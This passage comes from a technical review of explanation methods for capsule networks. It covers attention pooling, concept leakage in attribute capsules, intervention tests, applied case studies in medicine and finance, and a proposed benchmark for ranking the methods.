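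where $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\mathbf{p}_j$ are their coordinates, so nearby capsules influence each other most. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be the table of capsule vectors, with one row for each position. The network calculates an attention weight for every position and class, and uses these weights to add up the vectors:

$$\mathbf{Att} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{W}), \qquad \mathbf{S} = \mathbf{Att}^{\top}\mathbf{X}.$$

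$\mathbf{W}$ is a learned matrix, and each row of $\mathbf{S}$ belongs to one class. The network averages $\mathbf{S}$ over all capsule types and squashes each row to get the class capsules. The attention weights, averaged in the same way, form the map used to explain the network's answer.

Here each class divides its attention among the positions, rather than each capsule dividing a fixed total weight among the classes. A capsule on an empty background can therefore get almost no weight from any class.

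The network also needs the attention to classify anything, because all the classes share the same capsule vectors $\mathbf{X}$, and equal attention at every position would make every class capsule identical. The dynamic-routing coefficients in earlier sections were often dispensable because each class also had its own matrices. But an attention map, like a map of routing coefficients, leaves out the direction of the vectors, so a position with a high weight can still count against the class.

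Gu tested the maps by deletion. The test replaces a 5 by 5 patch around the most important pixel with random values, then does the same for the next most important pixel, and so on. If $f(x^{(k)})$ is the network's output for the predicted class after $k$ replacements, the score is the average over many images of

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

where $L$ is the total number of replacements. A higher score means that the map found pixels that mattered more. The attention maps scored higher than simple gradients, Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and smoothed versions of both.

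This test gives better evidence than the visual inspection used to support most capsule maps, and it includes a random ordering as a control. On Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients did worse than the random ordering. That may be an artifact of the test, because randomly placed patches overlap less and so destroy more of the image. The random patches also produce images unlike any in the training set. All the maps came from GraCapsNets, so the result does not show whether their explanations are better than those of a network with dynamic routing.

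GraCapsNets reached 82.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.6% for the 2017 design, and used fewer than half as many parameters. When both started from the same standard convolutional network, the difference shrank to half a percentage point, with accuracies of 92.0% and 91.5%. The convolutional network alone reached 92.1%.

### What else can a named capsule contain?

The attribute capsules in X-Caps and Proto-Caps are meant to identify the evidence a network used, whereas an attention map shows where the network found it. But a capsule that predicts its attribute accurately can also carry other information that affects the diagnosis, which researchers call leakage.

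In X-Caps, the label controls only the length of the attribute capsule's vector, whereas the diagnosis depends on all 16 numbers. If a spiculation capsule had just two numbers, nodules with the vectors (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) would get the same spiculation score because the vectors have the same length. But if the weights for a high malignancy rating were (2, −2), the first vector would add 1.2 to that rating and the second would subtract 1.2. These weights reveal the exact contribution of each capsule. LaLonde and colleagues state that they reveal the exact contribution of each attribute, but that is true only if each capsule contains no information besides its attribute.

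Nodule size is one thing that could leak. Both networks rescale each nodule to fill an image of the same size, so a small nodule may look blurrier than a large one. A capsule for margin sharpness could pick up that blur and pass on information about size. Tushar and colleagues found that, on two sets of screening scans, size alone predicted cancer about as well as size combined with all eight attributes.

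Prototypes limit leakage because the diagnosis depends only on which prototype is closest. But with 16 prototypes for each rating, the choice among those with the same rating can still carry up to 4 bits for each attribute. That is up to 32 bits in total, while specifying one of five malignancy ratings takes only 2.3.

Long vectors make leakage more likely. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found in synthetic experiments that the number of dimensions significantly affects leakage, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that richer vector representations of concepts tend to amplify it. Proto-Caps does not seem to require long vectors. Gallée et al. measured 93.5% accuracy on malignancy and 93.1% on the attributes with two numbers in each capsule instead of 16.

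Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted attribute $\hat{c}_i$ and the true attribute $c_i$ reveal about the answer $y$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. A positive score means the network's version of the attribute contains information about the answer that the attribute itself does not.

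Gallée et al. tested in two ways whether the attributes in Proto-Caps explain its diagnosis. First, they used whether the attribute predictions were correct to predict whether the diagnosis was correct, and succeeded for 94.1% of nodules. But the diagnosis was correct 93.1% of the time, so always guessing "correct" would have done almost as well. Second, they compared the weights that produce the attribute scores with those that produce the diagnosis and found an average correlation of 0.62. So the two calculations rely partly on the same numbers, but the diagnosis could also use much information that the attribute scores don't.

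### Changing the attribute to see if the diagnosis follows

A more direct test is to change an attribute inside the network and recalculate the diagnosis. Increasing spiculation should raise the predicted probability of malignancy, and correcting wrong attributes should make the diagnosis more accurate.

A capsule needs a second test, which keeps the attribute fixed and changes whatever else the capsule encodes. In X-Caps, a researcher could keep the spiculation vector's length but give it the direction of another nodule's spiculation vector. In Proto-Caps, they could swap one prototype for another with the same rating. If the diagnosis changes, the capsule is leaking information beyond its attribute. Neither LaLonde et al. nor Gallée et al. report either intervention.

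The Proto-Caps group did correct attributes in a later network without capsules. *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2025) describes HierViT, a transformer that predicts the same eight attributes. Whenever it got an attribute wrong, the group replaced the whole attribute vector with a typical prototype for the correct rating. Accuracy on malignancy rose from 94.8% to 95.6%, with no further gain after three corrections. The diagnosis therefore responds to the attributes in the right direction. But most attributes were already right, so most vectors were not replaced and kept any other information hidden in them.

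Tushar and colleagues changed attributes in their own model, which represents each one by a single number. Moving lobulation from a low to a high value raised the predicted risk of cancer by 4 or 7 percentage points, depending on the pretrained network. Spiculation raised it by 3 points, and sphericity, margin and calcification hardly affected it. The attributes do affect the prediction, but their influence is small compared with that of nodule size, which the model receives as a separate input.

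Experiments by Parisini and colleagues on simple coloured shapes show why accuracy cannot replace such tests. Two of their models predicted every attribute and answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted attributes with the true ones, one model was as accurate as a reference model trained on true attributes, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of its reference. It had learned to rely on details of its predictions that the true attributes lacked. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) interprets falls in accuracy after correction the same way. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because Parisini and colleagues found that a leaky model can still respond well to corrections, especially if it represents attributes as vectors.

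Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that lists of attributes are usually incomplete, so a network restricted to them loses accuracy. On this view, some leakage is harmless if the network still responds properly to corrections, which training can encourage by including cases where all the attributes have been corrected. The lung attributes are incomplete, since the radiologists in the 2024 study also wanted the nodule's size and position and the patient's history. But a doctor reading the eight scores can't see the additional information leaked through them. Supplying this information as a separate input, as Tushar and colleagues do with size, lets the network use it and the doctor see it.

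### Do the benefits come from labels or from capsules?

Gallée and colleagues' experiments on the lung nodules allow a rough comparison. The table includes a plain concept bottleneck, a network without capsules that reduces each attribute to a single number before making the diagnosis. The Proto-Caps figures come from the 2023 version.

| Network | Capsules | Average attribute accuracy | Malignancy accuracy |
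|---|---|---|---|
| X-Caps (six attributes) | Yes | 83.2% | 86.4% |
| Proto-Caps | Yes | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| Proto-Caps, diagnosis without prototypes | Yes | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| Proto-Caps, no attribute labels | Yes | – | 92.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | No | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| HierViT | No | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| HierViT, no attribute labels | No | – | 93.7% |

Proto-Caps's capsules represent readable attributes because the model is trained on attribute labels. Without these labels, it diagnoses nodules almost as well, but Gallée and colleagues acknowledge that people can't understand what its capsules represent. Attribute accuracy held up when only 10% of the training nodules had attribute labels, so relatively few are enough. Learning these attributes doesn't require capsules, since the concept bottleneck and HierViT learn them at least as well.

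The concept bottleneck and the version of Proto-Caps that does not use prototypes are almost equally accurate on the attributes, but Proto-Caps is 2.3 points better on malignancy. This difference could arise because its 16-number capsules pass on information beyond the attributes. It could also come from the earlier layers, which are convolutional in Proto-Caps and fully connected in the concept bottleneck.

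HierViT's lead over Proto-Caps also has several possible causes, since HierViT is far larger and started from weights trained on ImageNet. To isolate the effect of capsules, researchers would need to keep the layers, labels and vector sizes of Proto-Caps and replace only dynamic routing with an ordinary layer.

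## How do the explanation methods compare in practice?

In their taxonomy, published in *Neurocomputing*, Tawalbeh and Oramas Mogrovejo examined interpretation and explanation methods for capsule networks trained on a wide range of problems. They introduced a set of factors for describing a method and used these factors to sort the methods into four main categories. They wanted to give researchers a shared terminology for relating new methods to existing ones. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas had earlier proposed a similar framework for convolutional networks.

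The taxonomy finds that explanation has received less attention than interpretation, which is awkward for the field. Tawalbeh and Oramas Mogrovejo justify the need for interpretable models by pointing to healthcare, autonomous driving and the analysis of official documents, where people mostly want explanations of why the network gave one particular answer.

### Six methods side by side

A taxonomy helps people find a method for their question, but they also need to know how well each method works, so the table compares six methods from the earlier sections. Four of them mainly explain single answers, pose perturbation is mainly a tool for interpretation, and attribute capsules do both.

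| Method | Question answered | What it needs | Strongest test passed | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose perturbation | What does each number in a class capsule control? | A decoder; no extra labels | The capsule for an absent 7 did not produce a drawing of a 7 | One number often controls several properties |
| Routing-path masking | Which capsules are enough to keep the answer? | Validation images to set the cut-off; no decoder or retraining | An EM-routing network kept 97.8% accuracy on MNIST, down from 98.0% | With dynamic routing, the path for the predicted class kept only 78.5%, down from 99.1% |
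| Routing path visualization | Which regions of the image were routed to the class? | Capsules on a grid; no decoder, extra labels or retraining | Bright maps picked out 44 of 175 light echoes, with no false alarms in 175 other crops | Capsules that detected nothing can look important |
| Gradient maps | Which pixels would change the score? | Gradients only; no decoder, extra labels or retraining | Multiplied by a decoder's drawings, they matched a pathologist's outlines slightly better than rival methods | Squashing dims the map where the evidence is strongest |
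| Attribute capsules | How strongly does the image show each named attribute? | Attribute labels and a network trained on them | About 92% of predicted ratings fell within one point of the radiologists' | A capsule can pass on information besides its attribute |
| Attention pooling | Which positions did the network weight most for the class? | A network trained with attention in place of routing | Deleting the highlighted pixels lowered the output more than deleting those chosen by gradient maps | A highly weighted position can count against the class |

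The methods can't be ranked by these test results because the tests measure different things. Masking capsules or deleting pixels tests whether they influence the network's answer. Overlap with a pathologist's outline measures whether a map highlights the right region, and the accuracy of attribute scores measures whether the network can predict the attributes. The masking test also lacks a comparison with masking randomly chosen capsules.

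Six methods make 15 possible pairs, and the studies described so far compare only one pair on the same network. *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* made that comparison, testing attention pooling against gradient maps. The Guelph team set its routing maps beside Grad-CAM maps, but the two came from different kinds of network. Tawalbeh and Oramas applied both pose perturbation and routing-path masking to the same networks, but to answer separate questions.

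One reason for the gap may be that research groups overlook each other's work and so do not test against earlier methods. The graph capsule paper stated in 2020 that no interpretation method had been designed specifically for capsule networks, and Mansoori and colleagues repeated this in 2024. But Shahroudnejad and colleagues had proposed their relevance path in 2018, LaLonde and colleagues had published attribute capsules in 2019, and astronomers had been using routing maps since 2021.

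Papers that apply capsule networks to practical problems often mention interpretability as an advantage. The following cases show how much these claims have been tested.

### Deleting pieces of a protein

In *Capsule Networks for Protein Structure Classification and Prediction*, Rosa de Jesus, Cuevas and colleagues (2018) used 233 known protein structures to train capsule networks to tell apart HRAS and KRAS, two closely related groups of proteins that matter in cancer research. On structures flattened to two dimensions, the capsule network was 94% accurate, compared with 67% to 83% for five convolutional networks.

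In the abstract, the researchers also promise "improving interpretability through visualization of activation vectors". A decoder would have been too large for these inputs, so the network had none, and the researchers could not draw what each number in a capsule's vector controls. Instead, they took a single structure, 5XCO, deleted one piece at a time and measured how far each class capsule's vector moved. The network classified the intact structure as HRAS.

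| Deleted piece | Length in amino acids | New answer | Change in KRAS vector | Change in HRAS vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 87–104 | 18 | HRAS | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Helix 66–74 | 9 | HRAS | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Helix 152–166 | 15 | KRAS | 1.05 | 0.004 |
| Coil 117–126 | 10 | KRAS | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Coil 144–151 | 8 | HRAS | 0.36 | 0.61 |

This is better evidence than most capsule papers offer, because the researchers changed the input and observed the effect on the output. The longest deletion had the smallest effect, so deletion length alone can't explain the pattern. But they tested only one protein and did not compare these deletions with random ones of the same lengths.

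In the third row, removing helix 152–166 changed the answer to KRAS but left the HRAS vector almost unchanged, so the KRAS vector must have grown longer than the HRAS vector. The helix may have been evidence against KRAS, or the network may have treated the gap it left as evidence for KRAS. A map showing only the evidence for HRAS would have missed this effect.

The network's original prediction also appears to have been wrong. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, lists 5XCO as a mutant KRAS protein bound to a cyclic peptide, which matches the paper's first illustration. The paper reports the network's predictions but not the true class. If the structure is KRAS, the two deletions that changed the prediction corrected it, and the experiment describes how the network made a mistake rather than how it recognises HRAS.

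### From tumour pictures to tumour measurements

*Brain Tumor Type Classification via Capsule Networks* (Afshar, Mohammadi and Plataniotis, 2018) applied a capsule network to 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients and visualised the features it had learned. *Capsule Networks for Brain Tumor Classification Based on MRI Images* (Afshar, Plataniotis and Mohammadi, 2018) gave the network rough tumour boundaries in addition to the images, but left its interpretability to future work.

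The review *From Hand-Crafted to Deep Learning-based Cancer Radiomics* (2018) describes pose perturbation on a brain-tumour capsule network and concludes that the diagnosis probably depends on "features such as size and deformation". The evidence is a set of redrawn tumour images that change with the numbers in the feature vector.

Such drawings can show that the vector encodes size, but not that the network uses size to make the diagnosis. The decoder needs a tumour's size to redraw it, so training would put size into the vector even if every tumour type came in the same range of sizes. Researchers could test whether size affects the diagnosis by enlarging or shrinking the tumours in the input scans and checking whether the predicted type changes. Drawings of a tumour also can't show whether the network relies on anything the decoder leaves out, such as the skull outline that the Guelph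 maps highlighted.

*Capsule Network-based Radiomics* (Afshar, 2021) correlates the features a capsule network learned from lung nodules with standard hand-designed ones, instead of relying on judgement by eye. Most of the learned features rose or fell with the nodule's volume and diameter, but they had little correlation with its position in the scan. The network received cropped images with no information about position, so strong correlations with position would have cast doubt on the method.

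These correlations show what information the features contain, but not whether the network uses it. If larger nodules are more often rated malignant, almost any working classifier will have features related to size. Most of the features also correlate with the same two measurements, so they seem to overlap heavily rather than being disentangled.

Another network in the thesis combines two capsule networks, called experts, and adjusts the weight given to each one for every nodule. The capsule for the correct class was more active for larger nodules in one expert and for smaller nodules in the other. This division of labour is easy to understand, and the researchers could observe it directly in the activations. But it comes from combining two networks, and conventional networks can be combined in the same way.

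The thesis makes a stronger claim about a capsule network that diagnoses COVID-19 from CT scans. Captions beside the network's Grad-CAM maps describe the model as "paying attention to relevant locations of the image". But the maps cover only three slices, two from COVID-19 cases and one from a patient with another kind of pneumonia, which are too few to establish what the model usually relies on.

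### Mortgages without parts and wholes

*Capsule Network–Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (Tavakoli, Chandra and Bravo, 2025) used capsules to predict which Dutch mortgages would run into trouble within three years. The inputs were financial news, scores for how positive or negative the news was, and laser-scanned maps of the land and buildings around each property. About 15% of the roughly 14,000 mortgages were in the high-risk group.

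Routing runs separately within each type of input, and a different component then weighs the types against each other. The researchers describe routing as "a structured evidence aggregation mechanism". They do not claim that it assembles parts into wholes, and it is not obvious how a news story and a map could be parts of one object.

To measure what routing contributes, the paper compares models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen high-risk mortgage a higher score than a randomly chosen low-risk one (guessing scores 0.5). The full model scored 0.692. Replacing dynamic routing with a plain average of the votes lowered this to 0.663, and replacing the capsules with an ordinary layer of the same size lowered it to 0.648. The full model's score varied by about 0.02 between runs, and the paper doesn't report the variation for the two replacements, so routing probably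 gives a small but real improvement, even though nobody expects mortgage data to have a parse tree.

Tavakoli and colleagues' abstract describes an "interpretable fusion strategy supported by Grad-CAM visualization", but they acknowledge that they judged the Grad-CAM maps by eye and call the result informal evidence. The maps were bright near main streets. The researchers reason that homes there are in sought-after areas and so carry less risk. But the maps are for predictions of *high* risk, where Grad-CAM normally highlights whatever raises the score, so the bright streets would count towards default. Erasing the streets from the input and checking whether the predicted risk rises or falls would show which interpretation is right.

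Tavakoli and colleagues also suggest that users can tell which source of information drives a prediction, partly from the model's weights on text, images and sentiment. These weights have a limitation similar to that of routing coefficients. The text score, for example, measures how closely the capsules for two categories of news agree, so a large weight on a high text score doesn't show whether the news made default look more or less likely. The news also comes from a fixed period before each mortgage's observation date. Two mortgages observed at the same time therefore have much the same news, so the news can't explain why one is riskier than the other.

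### Alzheimer's scans explained without capsules

In *NeuroXAI-Caps*, Ibad, Samin and colleagues (2026) combined a convolutional network with capsules to classify MRI scans into four stages of cognitive impairment. They write that the model "bridges the long-standing gap among diagnostic accuracy, interpretability, and clinical deployability".

The explanations come from Grad-CAM and from LIME, which changes the input in many small ways and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. Neither method reads the pose vectors or the routing coefficients, and both work on networks without capsules. So even if the explanations are good, they aren't a benefit of the capsule design.

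Every number in the abstract describes classification, model size or speed. The maps highlighted the hippocampus and the ventricles, where Alzheimer's disease is known to cause visible changes, and Ibad and colleagues take this as support for the model's anatomical validity. But a plausible location doesn't make the maps faithful. The accuracy figures also need explaining. The model was right on 90% of its test images, but scored 99% in cross-validation, which repeats training and testing on different splits of the data, and 99.69% on scans from another collection, even though networks usually do worse on data from elsewhere.

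### Ranking the capsules of one network

A fair comparison would apply all the methods to one trained network and score them by the same test. The 2017 MNIST network is a good starting point because it is small, has a decoder, and has been studied more than any other capsule network. With the trained weights frozen, each method would rank the 1,152 primary capsules by their importance to the predicted class $j$ of each image.

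| Method | Score of primary capsule $i$ |
|---|---|
| Routing coefficient | $c_{ij}$ |
| Coefficient times length | $c_{ij}\,\lVert\mathbf{u}_i\rVert$ |
| Contribution | $c_{ij}\,(\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j\mid i}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$ |
| Gradient | $\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\partial S_j/\partial\mathbf{u}_i$ |
| SmoothGrad | Average brightness of the map over the capsule's 17 by 17 pixel patch |
| Grad-CAM | Value of the map at the capsule's grid position |
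| Pose length (control) | $\lVert\mathbf{u}_i\rVert$ |
| Random order (control) | A random number |

The table has no separate row for routing path visualization because, in a network with only two capsule layers, the map it produces consists of the routing coefficients.

The next step is to set the capsules to zero in order of rank, 16 at a time, and run routing again after each batch. After batch $k$, let $m_k$ be the length of the originally predicted class capsule minus the length of the longest other one, averaged over all the test images. The lead is a better measure than the length alone, since removing a capsule can shorten the winner and still widen its lead. With $K = 72$ batches, the score of a method is the average share of the lead that it removes:

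$$F=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_0-m_k}{m_0}.$$

The three capsules A, B and C from the first section show how this works if we remove them one at a time. J's lead over K is 0.532 at the start. Removing A or B leaves a tie, and so does removing any two capsules, whereas removing C alone raises the lead to 0.693. A ranking that puts A or B first therefore scores 1, and a ranking that puts C first scores

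$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.532-0.693}{0.532}+1+1\right)=0.57.$$

Of the six possible orders, four start with A or B and two start with C, so a random order scores 0.86 on average. If a paper did not report this baseline, a score of 0.86 might look impressive.

On MNIST, removing capsules in random order is too weak a baseline. Much of each image is blank, and removing capsules that detected nothing should have little effect, so any ranking that favours capsules located on the digit's strokes will do better than chance. Ranking by pose length does this without any information about the class. A method has to beat pose length before its score is evidence that it explains why the network chose a 7.

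With seven rankings and 20 random orders for each image, 1,000 images would need about 1.9 million runs of the routing loop. This is manageable because the convolutions need to run only once per image. The researchers should also repeat the experiment on several trained copies of the network, since rankings that work well on one copy might not work well on another.

Setting a capsule to zero is a reasonable way to remove it here if capsules over blank background already have short vectors. In networks where every primary capsule is active on every image, such as those of Mitterreiter and colleagues, a zero vector would be unlike anything in training, so it would be better to replace the capsule's pose with its average over many images.

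### Bringing in the other methods

Attention pooling and attribute capsules need different upper layers but can share the same primary capsules. The researchers would freeze the convolutions and primary capsules and train two more networks on top of them, one with attention and one with capsules for attributes such as thickness and slant, which a program can measure from the image. The explanations would be for different networks' outputs, so their scores would not be directly comparable. Gradients are available in every network, however, so the researchers would test whether each network's built-in explanation beats the gradient ranking.

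Pose perturbation doesn't rank primary capsules, so it needs a different test. If changing the fifth number in the capsule for 7 makes the decoder draw a thicker digit, then thickening real 7s should change that number more than the other fifteen. This checks the interpretation against how the network responds to images, without relying on the decoder's drawings.

### Random weights and a network without capsules

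To find out how much of a ranking comes from training, the researchers would replace the learned matrices with random ones, recompute every ranking, and use the new rankings to mask the *trained* network. They would then repeat the test with the convolutions randomized too. If masking by a random network's ranking removes the lead almost as quickly as masking by the trained network's ranking, the method is mostly locating the ink in the image.

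The last control is a matched convolutional network, and the 2017 design allows an unusually close match. A fully connected layer from the 9,216 numbers in the primary capsules to the 160 in the class capsules has 9,216 × 160 = 1,474,560 weights, exactly as many as the 11,520 voting matrices have in total. The researchers would replace routing with this layer, drop the squashing, and add a small final layer that turns the 160 numbers into ten class scores. They could then mask the same 1,152 groups of eight numbers, ranked by gradient. A third network that keeps the capsules but averages the votes would separate the effect of routing from that of squashing and the margin loss, much as the ablation by Tavakoli and colleagues did for accuracy.

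All three networks should reach similar accuracy, and each method's score should be compared with the random and length baselines from its own network. If the best ranking in the capsule network beats its baselines by no more than the gradient ranking beats its baselines in the convolutional network, capsules have not made it easier to find what determined the network's answer.

Images of single digits barely test routing, so the experiment should also include pairs of overlapping digits. In an image of a 5 and a 0, masking the capsules that a method ranks highest for the 5 should shorten the vector for 5 and leave the vector for 0 mostly intact. If the method only detects where there is ink, masking those capsules would shorten both vectors.
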